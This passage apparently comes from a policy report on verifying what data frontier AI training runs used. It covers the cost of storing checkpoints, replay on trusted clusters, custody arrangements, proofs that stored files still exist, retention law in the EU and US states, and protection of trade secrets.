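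Real crashes could also help an honest developer find silent hardware errors. If its training is exactly reproducible, the steps it repeats after a crash must produce the same hashes it sent before the crash, so a mismatch would point to such an error.

### The price of keeping every state

For years, the large American cloud companies have listed storage for immediate use at about $20 per terabyte per month for large volumes, and their slowest archive storage at about $1. List prices change and large customers negotiate discounts, so these are round figures.

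The example run would cost about $100 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A calculation from rental prices gives a similar figure. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on training a small Tamil language model, lists a server with eight H100 GPUs at $31.92 an hour, or about $4 per GPU. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token by the usual rule of thumb, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ for the example run. If each H100 sustains 40% of its peak speed, the run needs 25 million GPU-hours, which cost about $100 million.

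| State kept every | States | Storage | Standard storage for a year | Archive storage for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 4.8 petabytes | $1.15 million | $58,000 |
| 100 steps | 10,000 | 48 petabytes | $11.5 million | $576,000 |

With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a year of standard storage costs about 1% as much as the run. With one every 100 steps, it costs more than 11%, though archive storage brings this down to about 0.6%. If the verifier draws segments during the run and the developer deletes the rest, as described earlier, both costs fall to about a hundredth.

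Real states can be somewhat larger than the 12 bytes per parameter assumed in the example run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same ratio, with 840 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model and its optimizer state, but Beam's states came to about 15 bytes per parameter.

Storage takes a larger share of the budget for mixture-of-experts models. Their checkpoints contain every expert, but training them takes far less computing than training a dense model of the same size. Beam used 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters per token. Its pretraining took about 3.2 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at an assumed $5 an hour. Keeping all of its roughly 1,900 states would take 14.6 petabytes and cost $3.5 million a year in standard storage, about 22% of the pretraining cost. Even keeping one state every 1,000 steps would cost about 5%, compared with 1% in the example run.

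### Moving the files

Sending one state of the example run over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes 6.4 minutes. Sending all 1,000 states takes 4.4 days, and sending the 10,000 states takes 44 days. Cloud companies also charge for data that leaves their network. At $50 a terabyte, a typical list price for large volumes, sending out the 1,000 states (4.8 petabytes) costs $240,000, about as much as storing them for two and a half months.

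A verifier rarely needs every checkpoint. Ten exact replays require only the ten starting states, which take about an hour to send and cost about $2,400. Replays with a tolerance also need the ending states, which doubles the time and cost. If the trusted cluster is next to the developer's data centre, the states never cross the public network.

The developer also has to keep uploads from slowing down training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a model with 120 billion parameters on a single machine, describes an early version of the software that uploaded checkpoints from a background thread of the training process. During uploads, throughput fell from between 50,000 and 60,000 tokens a second to about 4,000. Once the engineers moved the uploads out of the training process, throughput stayed at 56,000 to 57,000. A frontier developer would presumably avoid this mistake,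 but developers should still expect some engineering work if a regime requires frequent uploads.

### Ways to shrink the bill

Archive storage cuts the price to a twentieth, but retrieval can take many hours and costs extra. That is acceptable for an audit planned days ahead, but not for checks that need the weights of every checkpoint. The verifier would have to run those checks while the checkpoints are still on fast storage.

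Saving numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the size of the files. Jia and colleagues saved their weights this way and found that the rounding added very little error to the replay. But the replay can't match the original run exactly, because it starts from the rounded numbers, while the developer's run continued from the unrounded ones. In principle, the developer could load the rounded state back into the model and continue training from that. The replay would then start from the same numbers as the original run, but the rounding would slightly disturb training at every saved state.

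Another method stores only what changed since the last save. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 5 to 20 gigabytes for such a save of its 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 840 for a full one. But that figure is for adjusting a finished base model, and it depends on most parameters staying the same. In pretraining, Adam changes almost every weight at every step. The developer could still compress the differences between neighbouring states, but the last digits of those differences are close to random and compress badly. If one file in a chain of differences is damaged, every later state is also unreadable until the next full copy.

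Thinning means deleting most of the older checkpoints. The Agaram team copied its newest checkpoint to another machine about every two hours but archived only one every 10,000 steps. The public models analysed in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) come with 154 checkpoints, closely spaced early in training and then saved every 1,000 steps.

If the developer of the example run kept only every tenth state, it would save 4.3 petabytes, or about $86,000 a month in standard storage. But to check a particular segment later, the verifier would first have to retrain from the nearest earlier saved state, which is 4,500 steps away on average. That would take about $450,000 of computing at the cost of the original run, so thinning saves money only if the verifier asks for such a check less than about once every five months. With archive storage, thinning saves only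 $4,300 a month, and a single request would cancel more than eight years of savings. Thinning also works only with exact training.

Finally, the developer can keep the weights and discard the optimizer state. This cuts each file from 4.8 terabytes to 1.6, or to 0.8 at 16-bit precision. The weights are enough for the memorization and weight-change tests, but an exact replay also needs Adam's running averages.

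The verifier could estimate the missing averages by computing gradients on the batches just before the segment. The number of batches needed depends on the developer's settings. With the common choice of β₂ = 0.999, gradients from more than 1,000 steps ago make up 37% of the average of squared gradients. Beam used 0.857, so almost nothing older than 100 steps remained. Either way, the result would be an approximation, so the verifier would again have to allow a tolerance, which leaves room for undeclared data.

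### The ordered training data

The verifier also needs the declared batches. At 4 bytes per token, the example run's 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, about as much as 12 or 13 checkpoints, and cost about $14,000 a year to keep in standard storage. Jia and colleagues count this copy of the dataset as an extra cost whenever the verifier may ask for a check later, because the developer can't delete the data in the meantime.

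Recording the order of the training data adds almost nothing to storage. If the developer packs its text into sequences of 16,384 tokens, as Reflection did, the example run has about 915 million sequences, and a list of their positions in the dataset takes up about 7 gigabytes. If a seed determines the order, as in the scheme by Choi and colleagues, the developer needs to store only the seed and the shuffling program. The developer also needs to store data only once, even if the run uses it several times. Beam, for example, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique.

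To replay 1% of a run that uses its data once, the verifier needs about 600 gigabytes of text, which takes less than a minute to send at 100 gigabits a second.

### The verifier's replay hardware

Replaying 1% of the example run takes about 1% of the original computing, which costs about $1 million at market prices. Replaying a single 1,000-step segment costs about $100,000. The verifier could spread the 1% replay over the 60 days of the run with 174 H100s, or 22 servers. Renting them at the price in *Agaram 2.5B* would cost just over $1 million.

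Memory sets a minimum size for the cluster. The full training state takes up 4.8 terabytes and the gradients another 1.6. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the verifier needs at least 80 GPUs, or ten servers, to hold both, and somewhat more memory for the intermediate results. A cluster that small would take about 13 days for one 1,000-step segment.

An isolated cluster that both sides accept is hard to rent, so the verifier would probably have to buy one. At an assumed round figure of $300,000 per server, 22 servers would cost $6.6 million. Over four years they could handle about 24 audits of this size, at $275,000 each before electricity and staff. But exact replay works most easily on the same type of chip as the original run, so a verifier that oversees several developers might need several clusters and would use each one less.

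### Which cost dominates

| Item | Cost for the example run |
|---|---|
| Slower training to make replay exact (1.6–8.2%) | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Low-compute checks on every segment (1.3% of training compute) | $1.3 million |
| Replay of 1% of the steps | $1 million |
| 1,000 full states for a year | $58,000 in archive, $1.15 million in standard storage |
| Ordered training data for a year | about $14,000 |

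Computing costs more than storage unless the developer keeps a state every 100 steps on standard storage. The largest cost is probably the slowdown from exact training, which some developers may already accept. The total is between $4 million and $12 million, or 4% to 12% of the cost of the run. Shavit expects such costs to grow in proportion to the computing a developer uses. He also warns that developers would comply much more readily with a 1% overhead than with a 20% one.

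Since storage costs less than replay, saving checkpoints more often is a good use of money when the undeclared data spans many segments. In the earlier example of 10,000 consecutive undeclared steps, replaying 10% of the run instead of 1% would raise the chance of detection from 10% to about 65% and cost another $9 million. Keeping a state every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 would raise it to 64% while still replaying only 1% of the run, for about half a million dollars a year in archive storage. If the undeclared data fits into a single segment, extra checkpoints don't help, and each additional percentage point of detection costs about $1 million in replay.

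## Who should keep the checkpoints, and for how long?

Verification produces hashes and the files they are computed from, which are the training states, the ordered data, and the code and settings. The hashes take up almost no space and are useless to a thief, but the files contain most of what a frontier developer wants to protect. Somebody other than the developer must hold the hashes, since a developer with the only copy could replace them. Deciding who should hold the files is harder, because a dishonest developer gains if an incriminating file disappears, but every copy outside its control gives thieves another target.

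### Keeping the files with the developer

Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a strict version of developer custody for rival states that distrust each other's hardware. The verifier installs taps, devices that copy the traffic in a cable, on the links leading out of a group of AI servers. The taps hash the traffic and send only signed hashes out of the building. The developer stores the traffic and recomputes the hashes to check that the taps send nothing else. The verifier can later pick hashes at random, and the developer must then feed the matching data into an isolated set of machines on the same site, so confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

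Cankaya also lists rules that the United States, China and others might agree on. One would require developers to report AI systems during and after training. Developers would also have to commit all checkpoints, and the training data used between them, to at least one independent governing body, which would receive the commitments but not the contents. The developer and the governing body would both keep the hashes, so neither could later substitute different ones.

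The paper is a draft open to correction, and the taps it proposes work best on the text going into and out of a finished model. To monitor training, the taps would have to read checkpoints as they cross the storage network, and Cankaya expects that traffic to be so heavy that they could probably only sample it. The checkpoint traffic alone may be manageable. In the example run, saving one state every 1,000 steps averages about 7 gigabits a second, although the developer would write each state in a burst.

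Under this arrangement, the developer doesn't have to trust anyone else with its weights, and the verifier can check the files against the hashes instead of trusting the developer about their contents. But the verifier still depends on the developer to keep the files. If they are lost through fire, bankruptcy or deliberate deletion, nobody can recover them from the hashes.

### Why extra copies are a risk

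A thief needs only the weights from one late checkpoint. In the example run, these take up 0.8 terabytes at 16-bit precision, which a thief could copy over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in under two hours. The stolen model may also be easier to misuse than the released one, because developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests only after pretraining.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and recommends that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. Requiring a second set of checkpoints elsewhere conflicts with that advice. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that keeping weights inside one data centre also helps verification, because inspectors who know that a model can't leave the building only have to monitor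 that building.

Checkpoint theft is less of a risk for models that the developer plans to release openly, as OpenAI did in 2025. Once the final weights are public, a stolen late checkpoint gives a thief little more than anyone can download. The training data and optimizer settings may still be valuable, and before release the weights are as sensitive as any others.

### Copies outside the developer's control

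A developer could deposit encrypted copies of its checkpoints with a third party. Software companies do something similar when they leave source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to customers if the company fails. The third party could also be a data trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees hold data for others and may use it only for agreed purposes. In either case, the copies would survive the developer's bankruptcy.

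If the developer keeps the only copy of the 32-byte key, though, it can destroy the evidence by losing the key. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids this. It splits the key into, say, five shares, so that any three can rebuild the key and any two reveal nothing about it. If the developer, the verifier and three other institutions each hold one share, the developer can't block an audit by losing its share, and the verifier can't open the files alone. The three institutions could still open them together if all three were dishonest. The third party also can't tell whether an encrypted file contains the right state or random numbers. The verifier finds out only when it opens the file and compares it with the committed hash, so it should treat a file that doesn't match as missing.

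A verifier that holds readable copies of the checkpoints is protected against deletion and can run any test without asking the developer. But the developer then has to trust the verifier's honesty and security, which rival states will not do. Some developers might accept a domestic regulator, but one that kept checkpoints from every large company would be an unusually attractive target.

The developer and verifier can also split custody by file. The developer keeps everything until the verifier has drawn the segments to be replayed, then puts the states and data for those segments in a small store at the developer's site that opens only with both parties' keys. In the example run, the store would hold 48 terabytes of states and about 600 gigabytes of data for ten exact replays.

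| Who holds the files | What the verifier must trust | What the developer must trust | If the files disappear | If someone steals the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer's care in keeping them | Nobody | No replay is possible | The thief gets usable weights, but custody has added no new target |
| Third party, encrypted | The third party's storage and the key-holders | Enough key-holders to refuse an improper request | The developer may have another copy | The thief needs the key as well |
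| Verifier | Its own storage | The verifier's honesty and security | The verifier can't blame the developer | The thief gets usable weights |
| Developer, with drawn states under two locks | The developer's care until the draw, then the locks | The locks | Before the draw, the developer is responsible; afterwards, both are | The thief has to break into the developer's site |

For frontier weights, the split arrangement seems the best compromise. It creates few new copies, all on site, and it removes the developer's sole control over the files that matter most. Two or more independent bodies should hold the hashes, because a single body could lose them or face pressure to alter them.

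### Checking that a file still exists

If the developer keeps the checkpoint files, the verifier will want to know that they still exist, preferably long before it needs them. Asking the developer to hash a file again doesn't help, because the developer can repeat the old hash without having the file.

The simplest check is to sample blocks of the stored state. The developer divides a 4.8-terabyte state into 4.8 million one-megabyte blocks and commits to the root of a Merkle tree over them instead of a single hash of the file. Later the verifier picks 300 blocks at random, and the developer has to produce each one with the 23 or so hashes that connect it to the root. The verifier has a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of the blocks are missing, but only a 0.006% chance if one block is missing, which is still enough to prevent an exact replay.

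Proofs of retrievability close that gap. Many of them use an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks. Suppose any 90% of the stored blocks are enough to rebuild the file. A developer would then have to destroy more than 10% of them to make the state unusable, and checking 44 random blocks would detect this with 99% probability. The method also protects an honest developer against a few bad disks.

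Anthoine, Dumas and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage*, make the storage provider compute on the whole file instead. Their scheme treats the file as a table of numbers M. Someone who has the file picks a secret row of random numbers u, computes v = uM, and keeps only u and v. For an audit, the verifier sends a random column x, the provider returns y = Mx, and the verifier checks that

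u·y = v·x

Both sides equal uMx if the provider used the real file. For example, suppose M has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and u is (5, 6). Then v is (23, 34). If the verifier sends x = (7, 8), an honest provider returns y = (23, 53), and both sides equal 433. If the provider had lost the 4 and replaced it with a 5, it would return (23, 61), and the left side would be 481 instead of 433. The real scheme uses much larger tables and keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. A provider that has lost any part of the file has a negligible chance of passing.

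In a test on Google's cloud, auditing a 1-terabyte file took just under five minutes and cost less than $0.08. If time and cost grow in proportion to size, auditing one state of the example run would take about 24 minutes and cost about $0.40, and auditing all 1,000 states would cost about $380. Earlier proofs of retrievability required storage of 2 to 10 times the file's size, while this one needs only slightly more than the file's size but more computing for each audit. Anthoine and colleagues prove that no scheme can make both the extra storage and the work of auditing very small. An audit that reads the whole file is also poorly suited to checkpoints in slow archive storage, where every read costs extra, so a yearly audit would make more sense there than a daily one.

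The scheme assumes that the party checking the file once had it, which is true of a customer who rents cloud storage but not of a verifier who has received only hashes. The developer can't prepare u and v itself, because anyone who knows both can invent an answer that passes without the file. The trusted cluster would have to read each state once to compute them. Sampling blocks from a Merkle tree needs no such preparation.

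An answer y also contains sums of the developer's weights. Anthoine and colleagues prove that a provider who passes the audits must have the file by showing how to rebuild it from enough answers. Rebuilding a state of the example run, arranged as a square table of 8-byte numbers, would take about 775,000 audits, so a few audits a year reveal very little.

Some regimes might require a second copy in another building. Anthoine and colleagues describe a related family of methods, proofs of replication, which check that a provider keeps several copies. Some of these use an encoding so slow that a provider with only one copy can't produce the others in time to answer a check.

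### Storing sensitive training data

Training data raises a different problem, because other people may own it or appear in it. Baker and colleagues point out that replay requires someone to store material that could include medical records or classified intelligence. Storage alone creates a risk of leaks and may conflict with data protection law. They list five ways to reduce the problem, which a regime could combine:

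- Owners of small amounts of data could simply declare that their data complies, without further checks.
- Data owners, especially large organizations, could keep their own logs and submit them on request.
- The storage period could be short, perhaps days, particularly when checks find no discrepancies.
- The data could stay in encrypted form in a physically secure data centre, in the owner's own jurisdiction, or both.
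- The developer could keep only a small random sample.

Baker and colleagues write mainly about users' prompts to a model, and some options suit pretraining better than others. The first would be dangerous here because 300 million tokens of undeclared biology text is a small amount of data for the example run. The second could work for a publisher that licenses its archive to a developer, but the publisher could then stop a replay by withholding its text.

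The last option depends on who chooses the sample. If the developer keeps only items whose hash falls in a certain range, the sample looks random, but the developer could exclude an item by changing it slightly until its hash fell outside the range. In training, that could be as easy as altering one character in a document before committing to it. Baker and colleagues therefore think it more feasible for the verifier to draw the sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the data.

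Legal requests to delete personal data would be hard to reconcile with replay. If the developer removes one document from its archive, nobody can repeat the step that used it. Replay of that segment would stop there unless the developer had saved another full state just after the step. A regime could allow a few such gaps, but should require the developer to report them before the draw and let the verifier replay the segment before the data is deleted.

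### How long to keep each kind of record

Checkpoints need to be kept at least until the verifier has sampled segments of the run and finished replaying them. Very short retention periods have a precedent in US federal rules, which until May 2026 required agencies at the highest of four logging levels to keep complete records of their network traffic for 72 hours, as Cankaya notes. Keeping checkpoints for a few days is enough if the verifier samples during the run and accepts that later allegations will be harder to check.

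A second natural limit is the end of deployment, when people stop relying on the claim. This works for a model offered only through the developer's own service, which the developer can switch off. But people will keep using their copies of an open-weight model after the developer removes the files from its website, so a rule for open models needs a fixed number of years.

Cankaya gives a reason to keep records even longer. If verifiers can re-examine old records with newer software, a cheat has to anticipate what future software might find. Once a segment has passed a bit-exact replay, its saved states lose most of their value, because no later method will improve on that test. If the replay allowed a tolerance, better methods could still find cheating hidden within it. Re-examination is likely to help most with the declared data, because a classifier from 2030 may recognize hazardous text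 that one from 2026 missed. This happened on a small scale with Pythia, when Kuditipudi and colleagues used a method from 2025 to discover that the data declaration was wrong for a model EleutherAI had released in 2023.

If storage is limited, the first priority should therefore be the hashes, which everyone can keep permanently, then the ordered data, then the states the verifier drew, and finally the other states. The developer doesn't need to archive the documents its filter removed. A verifier can check whether the remaining data is clean without them, and a collection of the internet's most hazardous documents would be worth stealing.

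A verifier can use the saved states and data only with the means to repeat the training. Cankaya lists what a developer must record to repeat a model's outputs exactly: the chip type, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions including any custom routines, and the batch sizes. To repeat training, the developer must also record the optimizer's averages and the random seeds. After ten years, there may not be enough of the original chips left, and the verifier would need software that reproduces their rounding, like the program Badash and colleagues wrote for matrix multiplication. A ten-year rule is realistic only if someone maintains such software.

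Storing checkpoints for longer also leaves them exposed to theft for longer, although the weights usually become less valuable as newer models overtake them. A regime could start by keeping all files on the developer's site, then allow encrypted copies elsewhere a few years after release.

### What a missing checkpoint should mean

Like Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Cankaya would fail a developer outright for a missing file, or for one that doesn't match its hash. A replay with a different result would lead only to an investigation, because the cause might be a technical fault. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. An agreement on AI could also make the refusal itself a violation, so nobody would need to prove what the missing file contained.

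Honest developers can cheaply protect themselves against the strict rule by keeping a second, independent copy of each state. If one state in 1,000 becomes unreadable each year, a verifier that draws ten of them after a year has a 1% chance of drawing an unreadable one. With the second copy, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. In archive storage, keeping a second copy of every state for a year costs less than replaying a single segment.

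If training is bit-exact, a fairer remedy is for the developer to recreate the lost checkpoint from the previous one, at its own expense and while the verifier watches. A match with the original hash shows that the loss was harmless, because undeclared data in that segment would produce a mismatch. The rule should also cover losses reported before the draw. Otherwise, the developer could falsely report a loss to keep a tampered segment out of the draw. If training is not bit-exact, this remedy doesn't work, so a missing file has to count as a failure.

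Between countries, a wrong accusation could be as damaging as a missed violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of escalation based on ambiguous technical evidence, and wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends with a finding of error or malice. Rebuilding a lost training state could be the first step.

### What the law requires now

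No current law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires developers to keep intermediate checkpoints or show them to anyone. Laws in these places require developers to describe how they trained a model or how they manage its risks, and to keep some of those descriptions for years.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation that covers the training process, the computing used, and the type and origin of the data, including how they cleaned and filtered it. They must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, and they must publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the example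 run takes 3.6 × 10²⁵.

The Act's general ten-year rule for records covers high-risk AI systems, not the models themselves. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that the Commission received in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Its signatories promise to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model's release. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can then request access to a model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. That power might extend to stored checkpoints, but developers have no duty to store them.

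Three US states have similar frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets but must keep the unredacted information for five years. A separate California law, in force since the same month, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

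New York shortened its retention rule before it took effect. The version signed in December 2025 would have required developers to keep their safety protocols, with records of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years (Orrick, *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law*, 2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It repeals the earlier article and requires developers to keep only unredacted information, for five years (New York State Senate, 2026). The new law takes effect in January 2027. It also creates an office that may consider further reporting or publication requirements in the interest of safety and transparency, and that office is probably the easiest route to a checkpoint rule in New York.

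Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The developer must keep the audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but lets the developer require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict copying or removal. This fits the split custody described above. An auditor could perhaps ask for checkpoints if a developer's published framework relied on data filtering, but would get them only if the developer had happened to keep them.

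| Law | Start | Longest period for keeping records |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Model documentation: ten years after release, for companies that signed the Code |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Unredacted versions of published documents: five years |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Unredacted versions of published documents: five years |
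| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Audit report: deployment plus five years |

The American laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example run would fall below that, but New York and Illinois also count computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could push a model over the limit.

Still, a false claim about filtering may already be illegal. New York and Illinois prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. A developer that falsely said it had removed pathogen research to prevent misuse would presumably break this rule, unless it had made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3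 million for later ones. By the deterrence rule given earlier, if a false claim were worth $10 million to the developer, a $1 million fine alone would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded 91%. The attorney general would also need evidence, and the developer does not have to keep the best evidence.

DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft under which the federal government would license the organizations that audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. In New York, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill from late October 2026 that would require assessments by state-licensed examiners and quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their own research. Licensed examiners with technical staff would be well suited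 to draw segments and watch replays, but the bill, as StateScoop describes it, would have them examine safety practices and risk assessments, not training records.

### What developers keep and publish voluntarily

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models and the possibility that the models' own interests matter. The promise covers finished models, so a verifier could compare the preserved weights with the last hash in a chain of commitments but could not replay any training without the earlier states. The promise would also end if the company closed, which is when a third party's copy would be most useful.

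Open projects publish much more because they don't need to keep their weights secret. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, along with the order of the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit developer of the OLMo models, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training. Anyone can copy these files, so custody is not a problem and no single deletion can destroy the record. Most of the experiments described earlier on detecting undeclared data depended on releases of this kind.

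Publishing checkpoints after a run proves less than committing to their hashes during it. Neither EleutherAI nor the Allen Institute seems to have given outsiders hashes while its models were training, so a sceptic has to trust that the published checkpoints are the original ones. The hashes and checkpoints that Donaghy and colleagues published for OPEN-1B come closest to a full record.

A frontier developer that wants to keep its weights secret could still publish hashes of its checkpoints as training proceeds. Doing so would cost almost nothing, create no new copy of the model, and let the developer prove its claims later if a law or treaty required proof. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to do this.

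## What can a verifier check without seeing trade secrets?

Hashes protect a developer's secrets only until the verifier needs to test something. Replaying training requires the weights, the optimizer's averages, the data and the settings, and a rival that obtained them could copy the model. The protocol by Choi and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming the developer trusts the verifier with the whole transcript. A developer might trust a domestic regulator that much but is unlikely to trust a foreign government, so later designs are meant to run the checks where the verifier can't see the files.

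### What the files would reveal

The architecture is the easiest thing to read from a checkpoint. The shapes of the weight matrices give the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary.

A rival with two full training states one step apart could calculate the learning rate. Adam moves each weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate, and the second state contains both m and v. If m/√v is 0.5 for some weight and that weight moved by 0.0001, η is about 0.0002. Pairs from different points in the run would reveal the whole schedule. States 1,000 steps apart give only a rough estimate, so the short intervals that help a verifier would also reveal more to a rival.

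Checkpoints also leak the data mixture, because a rival can run the same memorization tests as a verifier. Using its own collections of code, novels and scientific papers, the rival could measure which kinds of text each checkpoint had just improved on and estimate their proportions. The declared data would show the mixture directly, along with what the developer had filtered out.

Developers already guard details of how they train their models. OpenAI omitted the architecture, training compute and dataset construction from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition as one reason. In December 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block California's law on training-data summaries, arguing that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets.

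### What the law protects

In the United States and the European Union, information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that gave checkpoints to an auditor without a confidentiality agreement could therefore lose legal protection for them.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission and national authorities must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion rule is hard to reconcile with storing checkpoints for years, but much easier to follow if regulators test them on the developer's site. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorization can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired.

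The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. But the company had no such claim for data it submitted after the law had made clear how the government could use them. A checkpoint law would be less open to such claims if it stated from the start who may see which information.

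None of this helps much between rival states. A developer can't expect a foreign court to punish its own country's inspectors for copying a model, so an international regime has to make copying physically difficult.

### How much the verifier sees

| What the verifier gets | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Hashes only | The developer fixed the files by a certain date. The hashes prove nothing about the data until somebody opens the files |
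| Summary statistics, such as losses, weight changes and token counts by source | Very little if the developer computes them, but they help the verifier choose segments to replay |
| A pass or fail for each drawn segment, tested on a trusted cluster | The drawn segments used the declared data, and that data passes the verifier's content tests |
| Full access to the transcript | The same as above, plus any test the verifier thinks of later |

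Even hashes can reveal which public web pages the developer used if the verifier gets one for every document, as in the seed rule by Choi and colleagues. Anyone with that list could hash public pages and look for matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each document before hashing it. But the developer could then try many strings until the seed produced a data order it liked, so the verifier should add its own random number to the seed after the developer has committed to the list.

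Summary statistics reveal more and are weaker evidence. A loss curve shows a rival how efficiently the developer trains, but a dishonest developer can invent one. Nguyen and colleagues found that detectors could hardly tell copied statistics from real ones. For one of these statistics, the weight change, Shavit suggests that the developer report the distance between two checkpoints along with a cryptographic proof that the files behind the two hashes are that far apart. The verifier could use the distances to pick segments for replay without seeing any weights.

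Full access helps a verifier less than one might expect, because it doesn't change the result of a replay or let the verifier run more replays. It does let the verifier follow up suspicions and have people read the data. That matters most when the two sides disagree about whether a document is hazardous, which a pass or fail result can't settle.

### The air-gapped trusted cluster

Shavit proposes running the checks on a small cluster that has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The replay itself is the same as before, but the files go only into the cluster:

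1. The verifier, which already has the developer's hashes, chooses the segments to test and a random sample of the data.
2. It enters the hashes into the cluster, and the developer enters the files.
3. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes and replays the segments.
4. It reports "passed" or "failed", and a failure leads to an investigation.

The same cluster can test whether the declared data contains hazardous text. Shavit suggests testing a random sample, but the verifier of the example run could afford to test all the data. With a 1-billion-parameter classifier, scoring 15 trillion tokens would take about 21,000 GPU-hours, or about five days on the 22 servers described earlier, and cost roughly $80,000. Loading the 60 terabytes of data would take 80 minutes at 100 gigabits a second. A sample can easily miss a small amount of hazardous text. If 300 million tokens of it were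 spread through the declared data, the verifier would have to draw about 150,000 passages for a 95% chance of finding any of it.

The developer has to trust that the cluster can't leak, and the verifier has to trust that it computes correctly, so Baker and colleagues divide the work between them. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines, while people the developer trusts control the room, blocking radio signals, checking what is on the monitors and searching operators for storage devices as they leave. Alternatively, a third party that both sides trust could run the cluster. The US Census Bureau has a similar arrangement for statistics, with secure centres where outside researchers can work on sensitive data.

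A pass or fail is a single bit, so the verifier couldn't extract the weights this way, because they take up more than 6 trillion bits. But twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pin down a number, such as the share of code in the data mixture, to one part in a million. The developer should therefore approve the kinds of questions as well as the length of the answers. Baker and colleagues note, however, that a developer who knows the tests in detail can prepare for them.

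Choosing the replay chips is harder. The cluster would ideally use the developer's type of chip, but a verifier in another country may suspect that the manufacturer has built hidden functions into it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts, though the results would be approximate unless both kinds of chip add and round in the same way. The verifier could also imitate the developer's chips in software. One expert they interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing as the original, which would cost about $1 million for a single step of the example run.

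In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building such clusters as an open task, and nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated one for replaying training. The replay experiments described earlier ran on the researchers' own machines and did not have to protect any secrets.

### Having the developer replay the segment

Shavit also mentions, as an idea for future research, that the developer could do most of the replay itself. The verifier would draw a segment, and the developer would rerun it on its own cluster and return more closely spaced checkpoints. The trusted cluster would then need to check only a few properties of these checkpoints.

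For the example run, the developer might return a training state every 10 steps for a sampled segment of 1,000 steps. The verifier could then replay one 10-step stretch on the smallest cluster that can hold the training state, which would take about three hours instead of the 13 days needed to replay the whole segment.

A dishonest developer would have an advantage here because it creates the new checkpoints after learning which segment the verifier has drawn. It could train honestly on the declared data for 990 steps and put the whole discrepancy into the last 10. A verifier that replayed one stretch at random would have a 1% chance of finding it.

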